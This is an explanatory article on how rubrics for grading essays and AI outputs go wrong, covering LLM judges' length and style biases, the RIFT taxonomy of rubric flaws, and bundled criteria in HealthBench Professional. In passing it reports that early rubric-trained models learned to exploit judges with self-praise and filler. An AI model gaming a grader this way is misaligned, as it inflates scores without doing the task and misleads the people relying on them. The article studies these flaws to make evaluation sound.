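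Flagging a known kind of bad essay only removes it from automatic scoring, whereas changing what earns points also affects tricks that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a rubric has the criterion "uses advanced vocabulary". A penalty for strings of unrelated rare words would catch BABEL essays, but the rubric would still reward a student who writes "utilise" for "use" throughout. Replacing the criterion with "chooses words that express the meaning precisely" would remove the reward in both cases.

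### Language models as essay markers

A language model can usually identify a BABEL essay as nonsense, so it will probably not repeat e-rater's worst mistakes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models still give too much credit for length or for fluent but irrelevant writing.

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the 2001 study. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, a testing company, and examined a scoring system they had built. The system used GPT-5 models to check answers for behaviours such as suggesting ways to resolve a conflict, then used a simple statistical formula to turn the results into a score from 1 to 5. They took 545 short answers about difficult situations at work or in college, added different kinds of text and scored them again.

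| Text added to each answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Copying the whole answer lowered the score. In an earlier study of a neural scoring system not based on a large language model, the same trick had changed scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. Only the stock sentence raised the score, and only slightly. Walsh and Ivan did not test several stock sentences together, though a coached student would probably use several.

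Scores fell sharply when answers were paired with the wrong question. Random spelling errors made little difference until they affected about 35% of the characters, which was intentional because the test was not supposed to measure spelling. These are good results for a system designed around the right qualities, but the answers were much shorter than a GRE essay.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared how strongly human and model scores correlated with the length of full essays. On ASAP 2.0, a set of student essays, the correlation was 0.71 for human scores but only 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with length, somewhat higher than that of human scores. The main problem was that models were stricter or more lenient overall than human markers. A correlation with length does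 not prove bias, since longer essays may be better. A fairer test would change the length while keeping the content the same, as Walsh and Ivan did.

Very large errors in favour of long essays seem to be rare. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compared an open-weight model's scores for 12,100 TOEFL essays with the low, medium and high bands ETS had assigned. The model put only two low essays in the high band. They were 442 and 221 words long, against a median of 201 for low essays, but neither looked like weak writing. The researchers suspected missing text, a wrong label, or a human judgement that the visible text does not explain.

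The evidence that scoring systems penalise irrelevance is less reassuring. At a 2025 research competition, some systems answered questions about teaching material and others scored the answers. The organisers replaced some questions with nonsense by shuffling words, inserting random text or swapping questions between topics. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports that the average rating from the organisers' own scoring system fell only from 65 to 49. Some answering systems had identified the questions as nonsense, and their replies may have deserved a good score, but the organisers doubted that this explained the whole result.

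Style can also lower scores unfairly. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with informal or non-native wording below the human marks. The problem was largest in essays. In mathematics, Qwen and a Llama model gave most answers nearly full marks regardless of style, presumably because they could check the result.

Language models may also mark the same essays inconsistently. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark 67 Italian psychology essays for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility. Agreement with human markers was low. When a model marked the essays repeatedly, its rankings also agreed poorly with each other, with a median below 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models included GPT-4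 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since surpassed, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

### What carries over to AI judges

The tricks from 2001 and 2014 mostly don't work on AI judges. Walsh and Ivan's system lowered the score for a copied answer, and a judge that understands the text doesn't need to use rare words as a proxy for good diction. But that understanding doesn't help if the rubric itself gives points for surface features.

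A rubric can reward surface features even when the markers are people who understand what they read. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed a Korean study in which three readers used a 16-criterion, 100-point rubric to score six student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. Spelling conventions and suitable register (the level of formality) accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7%. The models' essays received full marks for spelling conventions in every rating. The students scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on those criteria.

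Six student essays are too few for a general conclusion about students and models, and the readers had helped develop the rubric after learning who wrote the essays. A writing test may also be right to award points for spelling. Still, nearly half of the models' lead came from two criteria on which the models almost always got full marks.

Like essay-scoring software, an AI judge may agree with experts on typical responses but disagree with them about responses written to exploit the rubric. The 2001 study suggests a practical test, which is to show the rubric to people who know the subject and ask them to write a bad answer that scores well. They should also try to write a good answer that scores badly, because a rubric can miss unusual strengths, as e-rater did with subtle transitions.

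Language-model judges are harder to test this way. E-rater used a fixed formula, so the same essay always got the same score and researchers could see which features had earned the points. A language model's scores can change with the prompt or from one run to the next, so one failed attempt to fool it is weak evidence that it can't be fooled. A model trained against a judge also gets far more attempts to find a shortcut than a student does, and early rubric-trained models learned to use self-praise and filler this way.

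## An audit of expert rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench

In *RIFT* (Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy), Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) look for flaws in the text of the rubric itself, which a developer can do before any judge has used it. Powers and Perelman, by contrast, found e-rater's flaws by collecting bad essays and checking their scores. The RIFT researchers work at Snorkel AI, which supplies data for AI development, and one is also at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

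The first version, from April 2026, sorts rubric flaws into eight types. For a later version, the researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics for tasks from the GDPval and Terminal-Bench benchmarks. They introduced known flaws into copies of these rubrics and tested whether a set of measurements could detect them. The measurements identified the right flaw in three-quarters of cases. They also suggested that about a fifth of the original rubrics gave more points to less essential criteria. Both results depend on a panel of five experts simulated by a language model.

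OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. Its tasks come from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and require finished products such as a legal brief or an audit spreadsheet. Terminal-Bench contains hand-crafted tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Snorkel AI also offers GDPval+, a harder dataset modelled on GDPval, so it has a commercial interest in how developers judge the quality of rubrics.

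### How the first version sorted the flaws

Three experts read 85 rubrics from five collections. Experts had written the rubrics in two of these, AdvancedIF and ResearchRubrics, and language models had written the rest. The work took four rounds:

1. The experts wrote free comments on what was wrong with 25 rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed a draft list of flaws from these comments.
2. In the next two rounds, they labelled 50 more rubrics with the current list, noted problems that it did not cover and revised it together.
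3. They labelled a final ten rubrics to check that no new kinds of flaw appeared and that they agreed with each other.

Each of the 85 rubrics received three sets of annotations, for 255 in total. The list of failures had three groups. Reliability failures, such as vague or bundled wording, lead judges to interpret the same criterion differently. Content validity failures occur when a rubric tests the wrong things or leaves something out, which is close to what Messick called construct underrepresentation. Consequential validity failures make the scores less useful, for example by making them easy to inflate.

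In the final round, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of labels, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.64. Kappa was lowest for bundled criteria, at 0.54. People can reasonably disagree about whether a criterion like the four-step plan in PRBench contains one requirement or four, even though the word "and" is easy to see. Ten rubrics are too few to say with confidence which flaws are hardest to recognise.

The team then labelled a separate set of rubrics and compared the work of experts with that of language models:

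| Flaw | Expert-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | 53% | 87% |
| Bundled criteria | 26% | 60% |
| Uncheckable criteria | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid criteria | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | 47% | 37% |
| Overlapping criteria | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal (good and bad responses score alike) | 21% | 40% |
| Criteria that reward surface features | 0% | 13% |

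A misaligned criterion tests something that isn't part of the task or relies on a wrong assumption about the task. A rigid criterion requires one form of answer when the task allows several. Experts made these mistakes three times as often as models, perhaps because an expert has a specific good answer in mind and writes down its details. The models' criteria were more often too loose to apply consistently. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 expert-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so small differences in the table mean little.

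Qi and colleagues also checked whether the flaws affect judges' decisions, using the two model-written collections that include human preferences between pairs of responses. Rubrics that led a judge to disagree with the human preference had 3.66 flaws on average, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation was only 0.162, so the number of flaws alone is a weak predictor of whether a particular rubric will mislead a judge.

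### Why the researchers did not simply ask a model

The easiest way to check a rubric is to give a language model the list of flaws and ask which apply. The first version tested this on 50 new rubrics and measured success with the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the flawed rubrics and raises few false alarms.

The best result was an F1 of 0.925, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved in detecting vague criteria by majority vote over five runs. A high score was easier to reach for this flaw because most of the rubrics had it. In a closely related analysis, 35 of 48 rubrics were vague, so a program that called every rubric vague would have scored 0.84. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 0 in detecting criteria that reward surface features, so neither correctly identified any of the four affected rubrics.

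Different models also found different flaws. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 labelled the same rubrics, the average kappa between two models ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. A developer could easily have received a different diagnosis by using a different model.

The researchers also tested for vagueness indirectly. Judges should disagree more about which of two responses is better when the rubric is vague, so the researchers had four models compare pairs of responses under each rubric and measured how often the models agreed. Given one vague rubric and one that was not vague, this measure would correctly identify the vague one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

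### Nine flaws and their repairs

The later version treats misaligned criteria and rigid criteria as separate flaws and adds bad weights as another. The table illustrates the nine flaws with an invented task, in which a company wants a memo of at most one page that compares two office leases and recommends the cheaper one. Lease A costs £310,000 over five years and lease B costs £270,000. RIFT's names for the flaws appear in brackets where they differ.

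| Flaw | Failing criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague (subjective) | Makes an appropriate recommendation | Recommends lease B |
| Bundled (non-atomic) | States the cost of lease A and recommends lease B | Use one criterion for the cost and another for the recommendation |
| Uncheckable (ungrounded) | States the correct cost of lease A | States that lease A costs £310,000 over five years |
| Misaligned | Recommends the lease with more floor space | Recommends the cheaper lease, which is lease B |
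| Rigid | Compares the costs in a three-column table | Compares the costs in any format |
| Missing | No criterion tests the length limit | Add "Is no longer than one page" |
| Overlapping (redundant) | "Recommends lease B" and "Advises the company to choose lease B" | Delete one of them |
| Rewards surface features (hackable) | Lists at least ten advantages and disadvantages | Gives the £40,000 saving as a reason to choose lease B |
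| Badly weighted (miscalibrated weights) | Recommends lease B: 1 point. Has a title: 5 points | Recommends lease B: 5 points. Has a title: 1 point |

The list of ten advantages and disadvantages resembles an example in the first version, where a rubric gives 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, even if they are irrelevant or repetitive.

Overlap is the easiest of these flaws to identify by mistake. The first version therefore suggests removing a criterion and checking whether the rubric still tests the same things. If it does, the criterion is redundant. Two criteria can be closely connected without either being redundant. For example, a program must compile before it can pass its tests, but some programs compile and then fail, so each criterion provides different information.

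Real expert rubrics contain such flaws too. The *GDPval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, shows part of the rubric for a task in which an auditor selects a sample of financial crime metrics to test. One criterion gives 2 points if the file is an Excel workbook named "Sample", which any judge can check. The last criterion gives 5 points for "Overall formatting and style of the deliverable" but sets no standard for either.

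Another criterion in the same rubric shows how to fix this. It requires large percentage changes to be easy to identify, which would be vague by itself, but gives examples such as a separate flag, a note or conditional formatting. The 5-point criterion could similarly name the formatting that an audit manager would need.

The official results for GDPval don't depend on such rubrics. According to EvalScope, the standard is still for human experts to compare pairs of finished products, and a model's judgement gives only a rough estimate. But flaws in the public rubrics can affect the results of developers who use them to score their own models.

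### How the measurements work

Most of the later version's measurements come from asking simulated experts in each task what they think of each criterion. Qi and colleagues simulated them because human experts for 60 different professional and technical tasks would be expensive.

A language model first reads the task and describes five suitable experts in one line each. For a review of how ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks, the experts were an emergency medical director, a paramedic who reviews quality, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. GPT-5.5 then plays each expert in turn and votes on whether each criterion is essential. The descriptions are based on the task and not the rubric. The same five experts assess the original rubric and every damaged copy, so a change in the votes cannot come from a change in the panel.

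#### The content validity ratio

C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio in 1975 as a way to choose items for tests and questionnaires. Panel members call each item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The ratio is then:

content validity ratio = (nₑ − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

Here nₑ is the number of panel members who call the criterion essential and N is the size of the panel. If four of five do, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. Five votes give 1, three give 0.2, two give −0.2 and none gives −1. A positive ratio means more than half the panel considers the criterion essential. The average ratio across all criteria gives one figure for the whole rubric.

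Like the expert review in PRBench, the ratio covers only criteria that are already in the rubric, so it cannot reveal a missing one.

#### Weight calibration

Weight calibration compares these votes with each criterion's points. A rubric is well calibrated if the criteria that the panel considers more essential carry more points, and its weights are backward if those criteria tend to carry fewer.

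In the lease example, suppose all five experts call the recommendation essential and only one calls the title essential. Their ratios are 1 and −0.6, but the failing version gives the recommendation 1 point and the title 5. On these two criteria alone, a memo that has a title but recommends the wrong lease scores 5/6, while a memo that recommends the right lease but has no title scores 1/6.

#### Failure score retention

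Even weights in the right order can be too small. Failure score retention is the share of the score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets everything else:

failure score retention = (total points − points for the failed criterion) ÷ total points

If a core criterion carries 2 of a rubric's 40 points, a response that fails only that criterion still scores 38/40, or 95%. This can happen even in a well-calibrated rubric. If the other 38 points come from minor criteria worth 1 point each, the core criterion has the highest weight, but the response that fails it still beats one that meets it and misses three minor criteria, which scores 37/40.

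Long rubrics are more prone to this problem because each added minor criterion reduces the core criterion's share of the total. In the four-criterion ibuprofen rubric, by contrast, a response that leaves out the bleeding risk loses 5 of 12 points and keeps 58%.

How much of its score a response should keep after an error depends on the task. Losing 5% may be fair if a legal memo is missing a citation but is still useful, but 95% is clearly too high a score for a memo that gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, because the client could lose the case.

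### What happened to the damaged rubrics

To test the measurements on rubrics with known flaws, Qi and colleagues had a language model rewrite some of the criteria in each rubric to introduce one chosen flaw. To make criteria vague, for example, the model replaced exact values with words such as "clear" and "appropriate". To make them reward surface features, it replaced the real requirement with one such as a keyword, a section heading or a minimum length. For the missing-criteria flaw, a program deleted some of the criteria instead.

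The researchers made 480 variants by putting each of eight flaws into about half the criteria of all 60 rubrics. For 15 of the rubrics, they also put each flaw into about a quarter and about three-quarters of the criteria, which added 240 variants, for a total of 720. They left out bad weights because these don't change the wording or number of the criteria. They also did not inject low signal, the first version's label for rubrics that give good and bad responses similar scores.

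Six of the flaws greatly changed at least one measurement. The table shows the clearest change when about half the criteria were damaged. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and many researchers consider 0.8 large.

| Injected flaw | Clearest change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards surface features | Lower average content validity ratio | −2.83 |
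| Rigid | Lower average content validity ratio | −2.04 |
| Misaligned | Lower average content validity ratio | −1.85 |
| Bundled | About 4 fewer criteria | −2.47 |
| Missing | About 7 fewer criteria | −2.30 |
| Overlapping | About 7 more criteria | 2.30 |

The content validity ratio worked well for the three flaws that change what a criterion tests. It also indicated how much of the rubric was damaged. When the flaw was rewarding surface features, the average ratio fell by about 0.16 for every additional 10% of the criteria the researchers damaged.

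The results for the other three flaws in the table are much less useful in practice. Comparing a rubric with its original easily reveals that seven criteria are missing, but a developer who has just written a rubric has no original to compare it with. After the deletions, the remaining criteria still looked sound individually, and a measure of how well the rubric represented the task fell with an effect size of only −0.38. These measurements would therefore give little warning of a missing criterion in a new rubric.

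Vague and uncheckable criteria were also hard to detect. They lowered the panel's relevance ratings slightly but did not lower the content validity ratio the way misaligned criteria did. This makes sense because the panel votes on whether a requirement is essential rather than whether a judge could apply it, and a vague criterion such as "Explains the risks appropriately" still sounds essential. The largest effect size for uncheckable criteria on any measurement was 0.32, and damaging more of the rubric did not make the flaw easier to detect.

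#### Naming the flaw

A classifier that combined the measurements named the injected flaw correctly 75.0% of the time. It found 78% of the rubrics with uncheckable criteria, because their relevance fell slightly without a fall in the content validity ratio. A language model asked directly to name the flaw was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the healthy rubrics as healthy, so it would have raised false alarms about most of them.

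But "healthy" here means only that the researchers had not damaged the rubric. In the first version, 63% of expert-written rubrics had misaligned or rigid criteria and 53% had vague ones, so some of the model's false alarms may have correctly identified flaws the experts had left in. To find out, someone would have to check the 60 original rubrics by hand.

The test was also easier than a real audit. The diagnosis compared each damaged rubric with its clean original. Each variant had only one added flaw, while the model-written rubrics in the first version's preference study had more than three on average. Even in the mildest variants, that flaw affected about a quarter of the criteria, though one missing criterion was enough to put the dangerous ibuprofen answer first. The 75.0% therefore shows that different flaws affect the measurements differently, but a developer can't use it to estimate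 how often the method would correctly diagnose a new rubric.

#### How merging criteria improved a measurement

Merging pairs of criteria is a flaw, but it made a rubric look better. The rubric's weighted average relevance rose, with an effect size of 1.50, and it rose further as the researchers merged more.

This can happen with the ibuprofen rubric. Suppose raters score each criterion's relevance from 0 to 1, giving 0.9 to "mentions bleeding risk", worth 5 points, and 0.5 to "is clearly organised", worth 2. The weighted average is (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 7, or about 0.79. If the rubric's writer merges the two into "mentions bleeding risk and is clearly organised", worth 7 points, raters may well give the merged criterion 0.9 because it includes the bleeding warning, which raises the average to 0.9. But a badly organised answer that gives the warning now loses all 7 points instead of 2.

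Qi and colleagues conclude that merging criteria can raise any quality score based on their average relevance. Their results support a slightly narrower claim, because the unweighted average did not change significantly. Still, a developer who uses a model to write rubrics and keeps the ones with the highest relevance could end up selecting for bundled criteria, which is reward hacking applied to the rubric itself. Splitting bundled criteria before measuring relevance can guard against this.

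### Whether five simulated experts are a panel

The content validity ratio was designed for people who form their opinions independently. Five characters played by one model may just repeat one opinion five times.

Evidence from another task suggests this is a serious concern. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four language models labelled the same 825 utterances three times, once in the role of one expert, once in the role of another, and once with no role. A single model's labels agreed more closely when it changed roles (kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90) than different models' labels did when they played the same expert (about 0.48 to 0.64), so the choice of model mattered more than the role. In a related test, simulated debates reached the same label as two human experts in 47.6% of cases with roles and 52.1% without them.

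Qi and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating some of the work with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the three flaws that had lowered the content validity ratio most, the new effect sizes were −2.51, −1.89 and −2.24, close to the original results, so the fall was not specific to GPT-5.5. But models from different companies can share a mistake, and the check doesn't show that human experts would have voted the same way.

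Some evidence supports simulated panels. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* (Boone, Loban and colleagues, 2026) developed questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of sick children, and compared human panels with panels of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 in roles such as surgeon or parent. The human and simulated panels agreed on whether an item was relevant 89% to 100% of the time.

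This is encouraging, but both panels considered most items relevant, so high agreement was fairly easy to reach. The human panels had only three to seven members. Boone and colleagues also used three different models, which probably gave them more varied opinions than GPT-5.5 alone would. They asked whether items were relevant, which is a lower standard than asking whether they were essential.

Panel size also matters. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how many votes an item needs before chance is unlikely to explain the result. If five members voted by tossing coins, all five would call an item essential about 3% of the time, and four or more would about 19% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, a panel of five must therefore be unanimous, so the ratio of 0.6 in the worked example isn't enough to keep a criterion.

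Larger panels can tolerate more disagreement. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* used the same ratio with a panel of 42. The minimum for a panel of that size is 0.29, but the paper set a stricter limit of 0.429, which required support from at least 70% of the members.

Random votes tend to cancel out in the average over a whole rubric, and even more so in averages over 60 rubrics, so chance does not cast doubt on the large falls in the experiment. Chance is more of a problem when a developer uses the five votes to decide whether to keep one particular criterion. Adding more characters played by the same model would not solve this, because the calculation assumes that the votes are independent.

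### Expert rubrics with backward weights

Qi and colleagues could calculate weight calibration for 48 of the 60 original rubrics. In 10 of these (21%), less essential criteria tended to carry more points than more essential ones. This is the most direct finding about the original rubrics, and it doesn't depend on deliberately added flaws.

This result depends on the simulated panel. The experts who wrote the rubrics gave more points to one set of criteria, while GPT-5.5, prompted in five roles, rated another set as more essential. The model's ratings may be right, since people who write 15 or 20 criteria can easily assign points one at a time without comparing them. But an expert may also know that a client would first check a detail that looks minor in the instructions.

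Experts can also have a good reason to give an essential criterion few points. Nearly every response to the lease task will name one of the two leases, so that criterion hardly separates good memos from bad ones. An expert who wants to rank strong models may reserve the points for harder requirements. But a response that fails the easy criterion then loses very few points. Failure score retention would show this danger even if the expert had chosen the weights deliberately.

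A human panel could settle the matter for these 10 rubrics fairly cheaply. Several people from the relevant occupation would vote on the criteria without seeing the points, and the rubric's writers would then explain any large difference between the votes and the points. If the votes matched the model's, the writers should change the weights. They would also need to score some existing responses with both the old and new points, because new weights affect a ranking only when the models being compared differ on the reweighted criteria.

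## HealthBench Professional: vague and bundled criteria written by physicians

HealthBench Professional is a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2026 to test how well language models help doctors with their work. Physicians wrote its 1,135 criteria. Dixit and Hosseini found that many criteria bundle several requirements. Splitting them changed models' scores by up to three percentage points overall, and by much more on some conversations, but did not change the ranking of the six models they compared.

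Language models also flagged many of the criteria as vague but disagreed about which ones. Studies of other rubrics show that a vague or misaligned rubric can cause a judge to choose the wrong answer when it would have chosen the right one without a rubric.

### The two HealthBench benchmarks

OpenAI released the original HealthBench in 2025. Its conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, and physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 is the judge. OpenAI also had physicians mark responses against 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time.

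OpenAI selected the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional from 15,079 that clinicians had with AI models. Some are ordinary requests for help with patients, documents or research, and others are attempts to make the model fail. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested their company's medical system on the benchmark in *MDIA* (2026), which lists OpenAI's reference scores as 43.7% for answers written by physicians, 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The official score includes an adjustment for length because, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), length can influence automated marking.

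HealthBench Professional has just over two criteria per conversation, compared with almost ten in the original HealthBench. One badly written criterion can therefore determine much of a response's score.

### How many criteria are faulty

Dixit and Hosseini gave GPT-5.4 the eight flaws from the first version of RIFT, described in the previous section, and asked which applied to each criterion or rubric. They then repeated this with other models and counted the flaws that a majority of five models found.

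| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid criteria | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Vague criteria | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Bundled criteria | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Uncheckable criteria | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% |

The models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between two models of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw. One model found rubrics that reward surface features in 1.6% of cases, and another found them in 41.9%. The models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether a response met a criterion.

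This difference makes sense because a model marking a response compares one text with one requirement, while a model judging whether a criterion is vague must also decide how much vagueness is too much. RIFT's definitions don't set that threshold, so the figure of 40.7% depends on GPT-5.4's threshold as well as on the criteria. A developer could use such counts from the same model to compare two rubrics, but not to conclude that two-fifths of the criteria are vague.

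A majority vote depends less on any one model, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, and it probably undercounts bundled criteria. The physicians used "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" in 372 criteria, 33% of the total. Two models checked a sample of these for real bundles that Dixit and Hosseini had split correctly. One accepted 74% of the sample and the other 91%. If those rates hold for all 372, about 24% to 30% of the benchmark's criteria are bundled, more than twice the share found by majority vote.

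The figure for missing criteria may be too high. When a rubric has only two criteria, a model can nearly always generate another one, whether or not a physician would consider it important. No human experts checked these labels.

### Splitting the bundles and marking again

To test whether bundling affects scores, Dixit and Hosseini used a method they call split-and-regrade. They split a criterion worth P points into its N parts and made each part a separate criterion worth P/N points. They left the other criteria unchanged and had the same judge grade the same responses again.

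The table shows what happens to a criterion with three parts that is worth 9 points, or carries a penalty of 9.

| Type of criterion | Parts met | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of" | 1 of 3 | 9 | 3 |
| "All of" | 2 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Penalty for "at least one of" | 1 of 3 | −9 | −3 |
| Penalty for "all of" | 2 of 3 | 0 | −6 |

Splitting lowers the score for an "at least one of" criterion and raises it for an "all of" criterion. For penalties, the effects are reversed. The effect on a short rubric can be large. If the only other criterion is worth 3 points and the response meets it, splitting the "at least one of" criterion reduces the score from 12/12 to 6/12.

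Dixit and Hosseini predicted these opposite changes and used them to rule out the possibility that the judge had simply become stricter or more lenient with shorter criteria. That would have moved scores in the same direction for both types of bundle. But a judge that marks consistently must produce the predicted directions, because they follow from the arithmetic. The experiment is mainly useful for measuring how large the changes are, which depends on how often real responses meet only some of the parts. Among 219 "at least one of" criteria, responses met exactly one part in 52 cases, or 24%.

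#### Results on HealthBench Professional

Splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered the average score on conversations that had them by 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered and judged, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers. Splitting "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that had them. (The paper's abstract gives 15.9 points as the largest shift, although its results include this larger one.) Over the whole benchmark, splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting "all of" bundles raised them by 2.7. These changes were smaller because many conversations had no bundles.

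Dixit and Hosseini then used two judges to compare six models on the 512 conversations that all six had answered. The table gives the scores in percent before and after they split every bundle.

| Model | Original score, Qwen3.8 27B as judge | Score after splitting | Change | Change with GLM-5.3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 | 51.7 | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 | 51.2 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
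| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 | 44.6 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 | 43.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 | 40.8 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 | 39.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |

Splitting the criteria lowered every model's score but didn't change the ranking under either judge. The choice of judge affected the ranking more. GLM-5.2 came third when Qwen was the judge, but fourth, behind Qwen3.8 27B, when GLM was. Splitting can still reorder models that are almost tied. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model and used only the 313 conversations it had also answered, splitting made two models 0.3 points apart swap places under one judge.

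Bundling therefore matters more to someone who relies on the score itself than to someone who only wants to know which model is best. For example, if a hospital required a score of at least 45%, Qwen3.8 27B would pass under the original rubric and fail under the split one with the same answers.

#### Two other medical benchmarks

The effect was much smaller on LiveMedBench, which has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. Splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and splitting "all of" bundles raised them by at most about 0.6 points. Responses to this benchmark met exactly one part of an "at least one of" bundle only about 10% of the time, so splitting had less effect. LiveMedBench also has about six criteria per case, so each criterion usually counts for less. The result is less certain because the benchmark has no standard phrases for bundles, so Dixit and Hosseini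 had to find them with a rule-based program. The two models that checked the splits accepted only 27% and 73% of them.

MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, and 39% of its 5,262 criteria are penalties. Under the Qwen judge, splitting criteria raised all four models' scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Under the GLM judge, it raised three models' scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points and hardly changed the fourth's. The order of the models again stayed the same.

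Penalties explain the rise, because a response that commits one of three listed faults loses all the points under the original criterion but only a third of them after the split. Penalties make up 53% of the "at least one of" bundles on MentalHealthBench but only 11% on HealthBench Professional. They make up 45% on LiveMedBench, so increases from penalties probably cancelled out many of the decreases there.

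### When a bundle is what the physician intended

Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark developers to write bundled requirements as separate criteria and divide the points among them. They acknowledge that their test shows only that bundling affects scores, not that the original scores were wrong. The physician who wrote a bundled criterion may have meant its parts to count together.

Some bundles are clearly reasonable. Suppose a criterion gives 9 points if the response tells a patient to contact "at least one of the following: a doctor, a pharmacist or an anticoagulant clinic". The patient needs to contact only one of them. If the criterion were split into three worth 3 points each, a response that named only one contact would lose 6 points despite giving good advice, and only a response that sent the patient to all three would get all 9.

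By contrast, suppose the criterion asks for at least one of three signs of dangerous bleeding. A patient who learns about only one sign could miss the others, so separate criteria would be better. The physician could then give more points to the most urgent sign instead of dividing them equally as Dixit and Hosseini did.

"All of" criteria raise a similar question about whether a partial answer deserves credit. A prescription that gives the drug and the dose but not how often to take it may be useless, so it is reasonable to award nothing, but a response that lists three of four possible diagnoses is still helpful and deserves some credit. "All of" criteria also work only if the judge applies them strictly, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges sometimes mark one as met when the response meets only some of its parts.

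A rubric writer can settle most of these cases by asking how useful an answer would be if it met only one part of the criterion. If that answer would be as good as one that met every part, the criterion should use "at least one of". If it would be worthless, the criterion should use "all of". If its usefulness would be somewhere in between, each part should be a separate criterion.

### How a vague criterion leaves the decision to the judge

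Words such as "appropriate", "clear" and "sufficient" imply a standard without defining it. The judge has to supply one, usually from what it learned in training about good answers. The standard may therefore differ between judges, or between responses graded by the same judge, and the score partly measures how closely a response matches the judge's preferences.

Suppose a patient taking warfarin has already swallowed one ibuprofen tablet and asks what to do. The rubric has the criterion "Gives appropriate advice about follow-up", and the response is "Watch for bleeding and see your doctor if you are worried." The criterion is vague enough that a judge that gives weight to reassurance could reasonably mark it as met, while a more cautious judge could mark it as unmet because the response doesn't tell the patient to speak to someone before taking another tablet.

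The criterion could instead become two:

- Tells the user to contact a doctor, pharmacist or anticoagulant clinic before taking more ibuprofen.
- Tells the user to get emergency help for bleeding that does not stop.

The response meets neither criterion, and both judges should now agree. A physician writing these criteria has to decide what the patient needs to hear, which the word "appropriate" had left open.

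Vague wording can also lead a judge to miss a factual mistake. *PReMISE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, gives the example of a rubric that requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that says customers have 60 days to return a product, when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. "Factual" is the right requirement, but it doesn't specify which fact to check. A better criterion would be "States that customers must return electronics within 30 days".

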